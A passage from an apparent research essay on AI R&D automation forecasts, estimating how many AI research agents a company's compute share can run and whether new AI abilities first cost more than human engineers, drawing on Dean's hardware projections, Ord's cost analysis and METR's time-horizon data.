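They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to 9% for each of those 16 points, and even that is very likely too high. The staff would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach 15% a point. But the authors think the effect per point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining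 acceleration in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Even then, progress in their model accelerates only if the whole feedback loop is strong enough.

In the model, if a company divides its research budget as well as possible, the share it spends on each input shows how much a little more of that input would help. A company that chose to spend only 5% on running agents would therefore gain only about 0.05% in research effort from 1% more agents. Under this rule and rough 2023 estimates of how capability trades off against quantity, running agents would have to take up between half and all of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. Those estimates are old, and a company that had just gained an SC would not yet have adjusted its budget. Still, a small compute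 share is hard to reconcile with the idea that more or better agents would greatly speed up research, unless the company is spending too little on them.

### AI at human speed and human cost

Suppose instead that an AI is as skilled as an SAR but only matches human speed and cost. If each agent costs $240,000 a year to run during working hours, the earlier company with 1,000 staff could run 6,250 of them on 5% of its compute, which is worth $1.5 billion. For the same money, it could run about 1,430 agents day and night, and each would finish about 4.4 times as much in a year as a person.

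| | SAR | Parity AI, working hours | Parity AI, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of speed | 7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Effect of numbers | 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Quality and lack of variety | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Progress multiplier | 26 | About 2 | About 3 |

The estimated effect of numbers is based on the same diminishing returns to extra staff as the SAR estimate. The parity AI still speeds up research, but only about a tenth as much as the SAR. Even this estimate is generous, because the best researchers cost far more than $240,000. At $2 million a year each, $1.5 billion would pay for only 750 agents, fewer than the staff they replace.

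An AI that can only code does no better if it runs at human speed. It loses most of the benefit of moving all the chips to one project, because the chips would again sit idle until the code was written. Removing that factor lowers the SC's 5.8 to about 2.8. The true figure would be lower still, because the remaining factors are also based on far more coding labour than 6,250 engineers could supply.

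The company couldn't make up the difference by buying more agents. At human pay rates, 900 times as many agents as it has staff would cost $216 billion a year, seven times its compute budget of $30 billion. Matching an SC's labour under the 27,000-fold conversion would cost about $6.5 trillion.

The gap between the SAR and the parity AI depends on how severe the compute bottleneck is. Leaving quality and variety aside, the table gives a factor of 21 for the SAR's speed and numbers and 1.8 for those of the parity AI in working hours, a twelvefold difference. If the elasticity is 0.5 and output rises with the square root of staff numbers, the SAR's labour gives a factor of about 6 and the parity AI's a factor of 2. The strict conditions therefore matter most if labour can replace experiments. If it can't, neither AI comes close to 25 times the progress through labour alone.

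A forecast that research will be many times faster as soon as a milestone is reached therefore has to assume AI speed and numbers close to those in the strict definition. A forecast of a gradual takeoff can start from cost parity, provided the AI keeps getting cheaper or more skilled.

### What would settle the matter

The most direct test would be an experiment in which an AI company randomly gives some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but expect it to be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead of people. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both doubled. Even this would improve on the Slack poll, which asked six people outside the relevant teams about compute alone.

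None of these would separate the effect of speed from the effect of the number of agents. A company could do that by giving some teams a few very fast agents and other teams many slower ones, at equal cost. So far, every estimate of the value of 30 times the speed comes from asking people to imagine it.

Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on agents, but they cite an OpenAI announcement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, the current share could be trivial or large.

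METR (2026) has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become better value than AI at improving a piece of software. The measure counts spending on tokens, experiments and human labour together. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Repeated measurements would show when AI reaches cost parity on larger research budgets. But a contest with small models can't show what happens when thousands of agents compete for the chips that a company needs for its largest experiments.

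## How many AI researchers a compute budget can run

The strict definitions require a company to be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 very fast agents for every engineer. Whether it can depends on how many copies of a model its chips can run, how fast each copy runs, and how many copies it takes to do one agent's work. Hardware specifications largely determine the first two, but estimates of the third are still mostly guesswork.

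### Why the same chips run many slow copies or a few fast ones

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, from memory. With a very large model, this reading usually takes longer than the calculations, so the chip's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, limits how fast the model writes.

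One reading of the weights can produce a token for many copies at once. The copies that share it are called a batch, and a larger batch spreads the cost of the reading over more tokens. But each copy also has its own working context, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the test results it has seen. The chip stores a processed form of this text in the same memory and has to read that for every token too. Each extra copy therefore takes up memory and slows the others down a little:

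*tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of model + number of copies × memory per copy)*

Dean calculates how many copies of a model could run on a projected 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB a second. His model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB at half a byte each. He sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for contexts, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes (GB) each. To generate one token for every copy, the chip reads all 5 TB of weights and 11 TB of contexts, which it can do 45 times a second. So 1,000 such chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

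Shrinking the batch speeds up each copy only to a point. Even if one copy had the whole chip, reading the weights would limit it to about 143 tokens a second. To go faster, the company has to split the model across several chips that read their parts at the same time. In Dean's fast setting, each group of ten chips runs only ten copies. A group can read the required 5.3 TB per token about 1,350 times a second, so 100 groups run 1,000 copies at about 1,350 tokens a second each.

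The table adds three more settings, using the same arithmetic.

| Chips per group | Copies per group | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 96 | 9.6 million |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 137 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |
| 20 | 226 | 11,300 | 1,350 | 15.3 million |

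Dean's fast setting uses much more hardware per token mainly because its batches are small. If 20 chips could work together without delay, the company could run eleven times as many copies at the same speed, and their total output would be less than a quarter below the slow setting's.

Delays between chips prevent this. At 1,350 tokens a second, the model has 0.74 milliseconds to produce each token. Its 250 layers run one after another, so each layer gets about 0.003 milliseconds, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results within that time. Dean assumes the exchange takes no time.

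Measurements on current hardware are less favourable. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted a similar calculation to 111 test runs of an open model on Nvidia chips. It found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which by itself would limit a copy to 200 tokens a second. The chips also achieved only about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. But providers can recover much of the loss with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This can roughly triple output speed.

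Context length matters just as much. Dean assumes an average of 20,000 tokens. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context would need 6.4 times as much memory, so each chip in the slow setting could run only about 69 copies instead of 440. In Epoch AI's estimate of the worldwide output of Nvidia's latest chips, raising the input per request from 25,000 tokens to 128,000 cut the total from 6 billion tokens a second to 500 million. Part of that drop comes from processing the input, which Dean's example leaves out. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long conversations can force providers to move some of the context into slower memory.

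Dean's figure of 25 GB per copy also seems to rely on compression that he doesn't mention. A model with the dimensions he gives would need about 250 GB to store 20,000 tokens of context in full, so the 1,000 chips would hold 44,000 copies, not 440,000. Tenfold compression is realistic, though. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, would need only about 0.7 GB for the same number of tokens.

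### The projection for 2027

For early 2027, Dean projects that the leading AI company will use 4,000 of these chips to run research agents. They have the processing power of 400,000 H100s, about 6% of the company's compute. He chooses a setting between his two extremes, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second. The formula gives the same result if each group has four chips and 300 copies, and no time is lost between chips. By the last quarter of 2027, he expects 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, using two and a half times as many chips and a model a fifth of the size.

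Dean calls his hardware analysis "uncertain but informed", but he has less confidence in the 6%. He estimates the model's size by scaling up naively from GPT-4. He also "naively" speculates about the balance between copies and speed, and the company could just as well choose three times the speed and far fewer copies.

The chip is also a bold assumption. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips already has similar specifications, with 13.4 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 576 TB a second. But Dean expects his chip, which AI would help to design, to cost $600,000, while 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips would cost $3.6 million at his price of $50,000 each. If the company had to use B200s for its agents, the same 6% of its processing power would come with less than half the memory bandwidth, so it could run fewer than half as many copies at the same speed.

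One outside estimate supports the general scale of Dean's figure of 600,000. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models at once. If the leading company had 15% to 20% of the world's compute, as Dean projects, and used 5% of its share for agents, it could run about 250,000 to 1.7 million. Dean's figure falls within that range, although the two estimates may be based on different speeds.

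### From copies to agents

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 5% of the company's compute could run 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder (SC) at 400 tokens a second each, or 80 million tokens a second. Dean's projections, scaled down from 6% to 5% of compute, come to 58 million in the first quarter of 2027 and 97 million in the second. The estimates are therefore reasonably consistent if the SC arrives in March.

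Converting the 200,000 copies into 50,000 agents that each work 30 times faster than the best engineer is the harder step. Each agent gets four copies, which together write 1,600 tokens a second, and has 80 minutes to finish a task that takes the engineer a week. The estimate allows about 7.7 million tokens of output for a week's work, including any failed attempts. If the work took 23 million tokens, the same chips could support only a third as many agents at that speed. Nobody can yet measure how many tokens the work would take, because no AI has done all of the best engineer's coding.

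Other ways of converting compute into workers give very different answers. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, 2025) that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. When they instead divided OpenAI's processing power by an estimate of the human brain's, they got about 100,000 workers, roughly 500 times fewer.

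The number of copies is also hard to interpret without their speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes an earlier estimate that a company could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once. Dean's figure for early 2027 is the same, but the GPT-4 copies would each produce only 10 words a second.

### Why the projection stops near 6%

Dean keeps the agents' share near 6% to leave enough compute for experiments. By his figures, the balance between researchers and experiment compute has already shifted considerably by 2027. He estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments, or about ten for each of its roughly 1,000 staff.

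In early 2027, experiments get 14% of a much larger total, or about 980,000 H100-equivalents. If the company has 50,000 agents and each does the work of 30 engineers, that is about two-thirds of a chip per engineer's worth of labour. Experiment compute has grown about a hundredfold since 2024, and labour about 1,500-fold.

This helps explain why experiments, rather than agents, get most of the extra compute in Dean's projection for the rest of 2027, but it doesn't show that 6% is the best share. Dean doesn't compare how much another chip would contribute by running an agent or an experiment, and the answer depends on how well agents can make up for missing experiments.

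### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Dean's projection of the total has held up well so far. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data centre power that the company had about 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. It projects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute will each grow about fourfold again in 2026. The 1.7 million estimate is more direct than the earlier 2 to 3 million, which was calculated from OpenAI's share of the world's chips, some of which weren't yet running. A 5% share of 1.7 million is 85,000 H100-equivalents.

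The number of agents that a fixed share can run is growing too. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6 times. The capacity estimate includes memory and communication between chips as well as processing power. A company whose chips improved at the same rate could run about 77% more agents on the same share of its computing power without improving its model.

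Anthropic disclosed its compute spending in a share prospectus filed in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, close to the 28% that Dean projected for 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use.

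Spending 5% of Anthropic's total on internal agents would have come to about $450 million over the six months. The combined category could easily include that much, or only a small fraction of it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses one pool of chips for research, training and customers, and hasn't disclosed how it divides them.

Anthropic reportedly has roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal research platform. Epoch AI's figures of about $14 million in revenue per employee (May 2026) and $30 billion in annualised revenue (end of March) suggest that the company has very roughly 2,100 employees. If half were technical staff, there would be 28 agents for each of them, almost the 30 that the SC definition requires. But an agent on the platform may spend most of the day waiting for instructions. The count doesn't measure how many agents work at once, how quickly they finish tasks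 or how much compute they use.

In OpenAI's August figures, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each, so the average was at least $940 at list prices. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, an invented number, they would use at least $470 million of inference over 250 working days. That is about 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said it would spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

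The true average could be several times higher, because the heaviest users may spend far more than $7,000. But OpenAI's own costs are probably well below list prices, which would make the share of its chips used by internal agents smaller. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether internal agents use more or less than 5% of OpenAI's compute.

No AI company appears to publish that share, and the growth figure that OpenAI announced in July doesn't reveal it.

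### What an agent costs when chips are scarce

When a company is short of chips, the cost of running an internal agent includes the value of whatever the chips would otherwise have produced.

AI chips were scarce in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that, even with record investment, the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI noted in May that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. It also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold, though it considers those estimates highly uncertain.

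Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. A company can't fix such a shortage quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and compute bought at short notice usually costs more.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.29 billion in revenue. Each dollar of serving costs therefore brought in about $6.85, or roughly $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. Suppose an internal agent uses $40 of compute to do an hour of work that an engineer would do for $120. If that compute would otherwise have served paying customers, the opportunity cost is about $220 in lost income, which is more than the engineer would cost.

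This probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic might have to lower its prices to sell a lot more capacity, and some of its chips may be unsuitable for serving customers.

An internal agent may instead displace an experiment, whose value is much harder to estimate. Anthropic put about two and a half times as much compute into training, research and internal use as into serving paying customers, even though it couldn't meet customer demand. If it could have used its research chips to serve customers, it presumably thought they were worth at least as much in research. An agent that displaces an experiment would then probably cost the company at least as much as one that displaces a customer.

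Scarcity therefore makes human cost parity harder to reach if the comparison includes opportunity cost. An AI could go from passing to failing because customers started paying more for the same chips. A limit on compute share, such as 5% of the company's chips, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the chips could earn elsewhere.

The SC would be worth running even at these prices. In the earlier example, the definition allows each agent $50,000 of compute a year. If every dollar of compute displaced $5.50 of income, an agent would do the work of 30 engineers at a cost of $275,000 a year, somewhat more than the cost of one engineer.

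### What a company would have to disclose

To show that it had an SC, a company would have to publish its total compute, the staff it would have without AI, and the number and task speed of the agents it could run on 5% of that compute. The number and speed have to come from the same setting, because a company with Dean's 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies or have a copy write 1,350 tokens a second, but not both at once. Publishing the number of tokens used per task, including failed attempts, would help outsiders spot figures that come from different settings.

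The company could show that it has enough compute for all the agents without running them all. Suppose it has 2 million H100-equivalents and would have 1,000 engineers without AI. It must then be able to run 30,000 agents on 100,000 H100-equivalents. In a test on 1,000 H100-equivalents, it would have to run 300 agents that finish a varied sample of coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. If the test succeeded, the company could probably run all 30,000 agents on the 100,000 H100-equivalents, because separate groups of chips can serve separate agents.

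The company would also have to explain how it measures "5% of compute". The agents in Dean's projection for early 2027 use 6% of the company's processing power. But their chips have unusually high memory bandwidth, so they would have about 11% of the company's total bandwidth if its other chips were like H100s. Their chips are also unusually cheap, and at Dean's prices would account for only about 2% of the total cost of the company's chips. The same agents could therefore stay within a 5% limit measured by cost but exceed one measured by processing power or bandwidth.

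A company might reasonably refuse to publish its total compute or the size of its models, because much of this information is commercially sensitive. An outside auditor could run the test on a sample of the company's chips, check the total against its records, and publish only the number of agents per engineer, their task speed and whether they fit within 5%.

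## Whether new abilities first arrive dearer than human labour

The number of agents a company can run on 5% of its chips depends on the cost of each finished task, which may be highest when a model can only just do the task. If the first AI that can do a month of engineering costs a thirtieth of an engineer's pay, a definition that requires AI to cost no more than a human is met on the same date as one that ignores cost. If it costs ten times the engineer's pay, the first definition is met later, once the price has fallen tenfold.

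### Ord's case that costs are rising

In December 2025, Ord asked how the "hourly cost" of AI agents changes as they improve. He defines this as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in hours of human work. If running an agent costs $60 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $30, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

If time horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the price of AI relative to human labour stays the same. Ord suspected that costs were growing faster than that. Over seven years, models had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, although efficiency gains offset part of the increase in cost.

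METR couldn't give him the cost of each time horizon, because it keeps spending after a model's results level off, sometimes many times more than the result required. He instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task.

Ord draws lines of constant hourly cost, which are parallel diagonals because both axes are logarithmic. Along each line, doubling the money doubles the length of the task, and lines further to the left represent cheaper work. A model's "sweet spot" is the point where its curve just touches the cheapest line it reaches. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can do, and beyond it the returns diminish. Ord also marks a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks by only 1%, though he acknowledges that this cut-off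 is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Any length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | At its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | At the start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | At its sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |

By these figures, a 45-minute task costs about $10 with GPT-5 and a two-hour task about $240. The longer task takes less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much. With o3, a 90-minute task costs $525, compared with $180 for a person, and the agent still fails half the time.

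In the chart, models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledges that his chart covers only a few models and that he didn't plot cost against release date or calculate a trend line. Some models didn't submit answers until their budget had nearly run out, which distorts the ends of their curves. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been estimates based on an older model, o1, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. If they were a fifth of the estimates, o3's cost would fall from $350 an hour to $70, well below the engineer's rate.

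### Evidence that agents cost much less than people

Lifland and Jurkovic had reached a very different conclusion from METR's data in April 2025. They estimated by eye from a chart that AI was about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. At $120 an hour for a person, AI would cost about $4 an hour on the median task and $12 to $24 on average.

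A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual attempts, including attempts by newer models. It estimated the cost of each attempt from the number of tokens, then looked at each model's successes on tasks close to its 50% time horizon. For frontier models, the median successful attempt cost about 3% of what a person would cost, close to Lifland and Jurkovic's median. The ratio did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

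The author also recalculated the time horizons, counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human pay. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was 1/4 of human pay, 1/32 of it, or there was no limit. If expensive successes had been driving METR's trend, a strict limit should have slowed it considerably.

The 3% figure is probably lower than what a company would actually pay, because it leaves out failed attempts. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the figure doubles to 6%. Including failures made little difference for most models in the reply, but it noticeably raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3. Those are early OpenAI reasoning models, so Ord may have been partly right about them even if the pattern didn't last.

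The dollar figures are also rough. Most of METR's records included only a total token count, so the author assumed that half the tokens were input and half output. This could overstate costs considerably, because agents can read far more than they write and providers often discount text that agents reread.

### How the same tests support both conclusions

The two sides mostly measure different things. Suppose an AI completes ten tasks, each of which would take a person two hours and cost $240 in labour. Running the AI costs $8 for each of nine tasks and $228 for the tenth. These AI costs are invented.

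| Measure | AI's cost per task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | $8 | $4 |
| Average task | $30 | $15 |
| Budget needed to finish all ten | $228 | $114 |

The AI is 30 times cheaper than a person on the median task, eight times cheaper on average and barely cheaper on the hardest one. Ord's method is closest to the last row. The horizontal axis of METR's chart shows the budget for each task, and METR counts an attempt as a failure if it would have needed more than that. But an agent with a $228 budget doesn't spend it all on a task it can finish for $8.

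METR's calculation of time horizons widens the gap. METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task can raise the agent's horizon from two hours to three. According to the reply, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, yet GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the improvement in its horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the cost of a long task by a shorter horizon. If an agent spends $60 on a six-hour task, the task costs $10 an hour, but dividing the $60 by a two-hour horizon gives $30 an hour.

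Spending past the plateau can also cause confusion. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Treating the full budget as the cost of the model's time horizon would overstate the cost of most of that performance about sixfold. Ord's saturation point is meant to avoid this mistake. He also cites the chart from this evaluation as support for his trend, but METR warns that comparing absolute token use between the models in it can mislead, because they were run with different software.

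A company that hands over a large batch of work pays the average cost, so Lifland and Jurkovic's figure of 5 to 10 times is more useful to it than their figure of 30 times. For a new ability, the relevant tasks are the ones that earlier models couldn't do. The reply found that when agents succeeded, longer tasks cost no more relative to human labour than shorter ones. This is good but not decisive evidence against Ord's conclusion, because an agent may succeed only on the long tasks that are cheap for it.

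The comparison probably overstates the cost of human labour, and therefore AI's cost advantage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task lengths reflect skilled people who are new to the work, such as contractors. If a company's own engineer could do a two-hour task in 30 minutes, the human cost would be $60 instead of $240, and a 30-fold advantage for AI would shrink to less than eightfold.

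The tasks are also unusually tidy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, notes that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring and often have limited resources. New abilities on self-contained software tasks therefore seem to arrive well below human cost, so requiring cost parity would delay a milestone little, if at all. This may not hold for research.

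### Costs at the frontier in 2026

METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun is closer to research. Agents had to speed up a training program that people had already spent about two years improving. METR spent up to $10,000 on each of six runs and compared the results with a rough estimate of the cost of human work, $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so on this evidence they would not have been cheaper than people at any budget. Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Their expenditure horizons, the budgets at which people became better value, were $3,300 and $2,300 respectively.

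Opus 4.8 was good value for the easy improvements but very poor value for the next ones. By $3,300 it had achieved an improvement of about 1.3%, as much as people would have for that money. It then gained only about 0.2% more, which people could have supplied for about $500. If the run used its full $10,000, that last gain cost more than ten times as much as it would have from people.

These results depend heavily on the human price, which METR considers very uncertain:

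| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' work was also less useful than the scores suggest. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. However, the starting program already included some AI-made improvements, so the agents may have had fewer easy ones left to find.

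Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the agents' spending in most runs, which METR attributes partly to its own inefficient set-up. If that share held at $3,300, Opus 4.8 spent only $330 to $990 on tokens to match $3,300 of human labour. Counting only tokens, it was three to ten times cheaper than people. METR left out the contributors' own computing costs, but these were modest. Two of the most active contributors spent about $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. Whether this ability cost more than human labour when it first arrived therefore depends largely on whether the comparison includes experiments.

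Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Opus 5 or other models released around that time. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's performance on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task, but Anthropic was promoting its own product and the comparison doesn't include people.

The nine agents in the April 2026 demonstration compared more favourably with people. Their total cost was higher than that of the two researchers, but each percentage point of the performance gap they closed cost about $190, compared with $420 for the researchers. The last points are usually the hardest, so the researchers might have needed much more than $420 for each further point if they had continued.

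In mathematics, Epoch AI's runs on the Erdős problems in FrontierMath allowed $300 or 72 hours per problem, but the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. If, for illustration, ten of them had succeeded, each success would have cost more than $22,000. Judging whether the AI was more expensive than a mathematician would also require an estimate of what a mathematician would charge for the same results, including time spent on problems he or she failed to solve.

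### Why retries could make long tasks expensive

There is also a theoretical reason to expect new abilities to be expensive. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a five-hour half-life finishes half of all five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and an eighth of fifteen-hour tasks.

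This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every step right, with no way to recover from mistakes. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by repeating the process. Ord found that the pattern fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, but called the evidence "merely suggestive".

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, added prices. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. An agent's cost per attempt does too, but the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially:

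*agent's cost per success = hourly cost × task length × 2^(task length ÷ half-life)*

The table uses Stakenborg's main assumptions: a five-hour half-life, $17.60 of computing for each hour of human work attempted, and a person who costs $150 an hour. It leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work.

| Task length | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
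| 1 hour | 87% | $20 | $150 |
| 5 hours | 50% | $176 | $750 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $430 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $2,600 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | 3.6% | $11,800 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $180,000 | $6,000 |

In this model, the agent becomes more expensive than the person when a task takes about 15.5 hours, just over three half-lives. Halving the agent's cost would extend that limit by only one half-life, to about 20.5 hours. Doubling the half-life would extend it to 31 hours, so longer time horizons do far more than cheaper computing to make long tasks affordable.

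In this model, whether a new ability costs more than human labour can also depend on the success rate at which it counts as having arrived. With these prices, the agent is cheaper than a person whenever it succeeds more than about 12% of the time. At a 50% success rate it costs $35 an hour, less than a quarter of human cost, but at 1% it costs $1,760 an hour, nearly 12 times human cost. A safety team looking for the first sign of a dangerous ability may therefore find it expensive, even if it is cheap by the time a forecaster counts it using a 50% time horizon.

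### Where the exponential model fails

The failure rate probably isn't constant. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and Ord has said that Hamilton is probably right. If the failure rate declines at a rate in the middle of Hamilton's range, the agent in the table would succeed on 5% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 0.4% at a constant failure rate. Each success would cost about $14,000, which is more than twice the person's $6,000 but far less than the $180,000 at a constant rate. The agent would become more expensive than the person once tasks reached about 25 hours.

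Retries also don't work as the formula assumes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company would need one attempt for each task in the first group, while no number of attempts seems likely to be enough for the second, so the average of two attempts per success describes neither group. In practice, there may be no smooth exponential rise in cost between the tasks an agent can do cheaply and those where retrying is useless.

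Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, it rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a single half-life for all task lengths can't reproduce this pattern.

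The formula includes the cost of the agent's failures but assumes that people always succeed. In METR's data, about half the people succeeded on tasks of 90 minutes, and more than 20% did at 12 hours. This is a slower decline than a constant failure rate would produce, which would leave about 0.4% succeeding at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of 90 minutes.) If only one person in five completes a 12-hour task and everyone works the full time at $120 an hour, each success costs $7,200 instead of $1,440. A company's own engineers would presumably fail less often than contractors who are new to the project.

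Breaking up a task can avoid most of the exponential cost. If an agent can divide a 24-hour task into twelve two-hour pieces and check each one before going on, it loses two hours of work to a mistake rather than the whole attempt. Under the same assumptions, the total falls from $11,800 to about $560, excluding the cost of the checks. Some work doesn't divide this way, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

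The formula understates the cost of checking the agent's work. If a person paid $150 an hour spends a fifth of the task's length reviewing each attempt, review adds $30 to every $17.60 of computing. Automatic tests remove much of this cost, which helps explain why coding agents became useful sooner than most other agents.

The Redwood Research projects described earlier show that the half-life model can be badly wrong when an agent can test its own work. The AI produced what looked like at least three months of useful software, or about 500 working hours. With a half-life of 16 hours, the formula predicts more than two billion attempts for each success. An agent's half-life evidently varies with the work, and is far longer where the agent can find and correct its mistakes. A cost estimate from easily checked software therefore can't be applied to research where nobody knows the right answer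 in advance.

### What would settle the question

The simplest improvement would be for evaluators to publish the actual cost of every attempt, including failures and any experiments. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, recommend that evaluators publicise the price of benchmarking and take it into account. METR already publishes its raw data and normally runs each task six times. If it also published exact costs, anyone could calculate the median cost, the average cost and the cost of the hardest successes without guessing the number of input tokens.

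Evaluators would also need to run successive models with the same agent software and at several fixed budgets, because a single generous budget can't show whether a smaller one would have been enough. The most informative tasks would be those that no earlier model could do. For each, the evaluator could record the cost per success when a model first reached a 50% success rate, and divide it by the cost per success of hiring people who already know that kind of work, including failed attempts in both figures. If that ratio stayed well below 1 as task length grew from days to weeks, requiring AI to cost no more than human labour would rarely delay a milestone.

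For research, evaluators could measure the expenditure horizon on several difficult problems whenever a company releases a new model. They would have to choose problems the model hadn't trained on, which METR couldn't confirm even for NanoGPT. They could also measure how much people achieve with AI help, since a company can combine people and agents instead of paying only for agents up to $3,300 or only for people. METR expects that agents will eventually be better value than people however much a company spends, so the horizon will no longer exist. On a problem where that happens, a cost-parity requirement no longer excludes the AI at any budget.

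## How fast costs fall, and how long a cost condition delays a milestone

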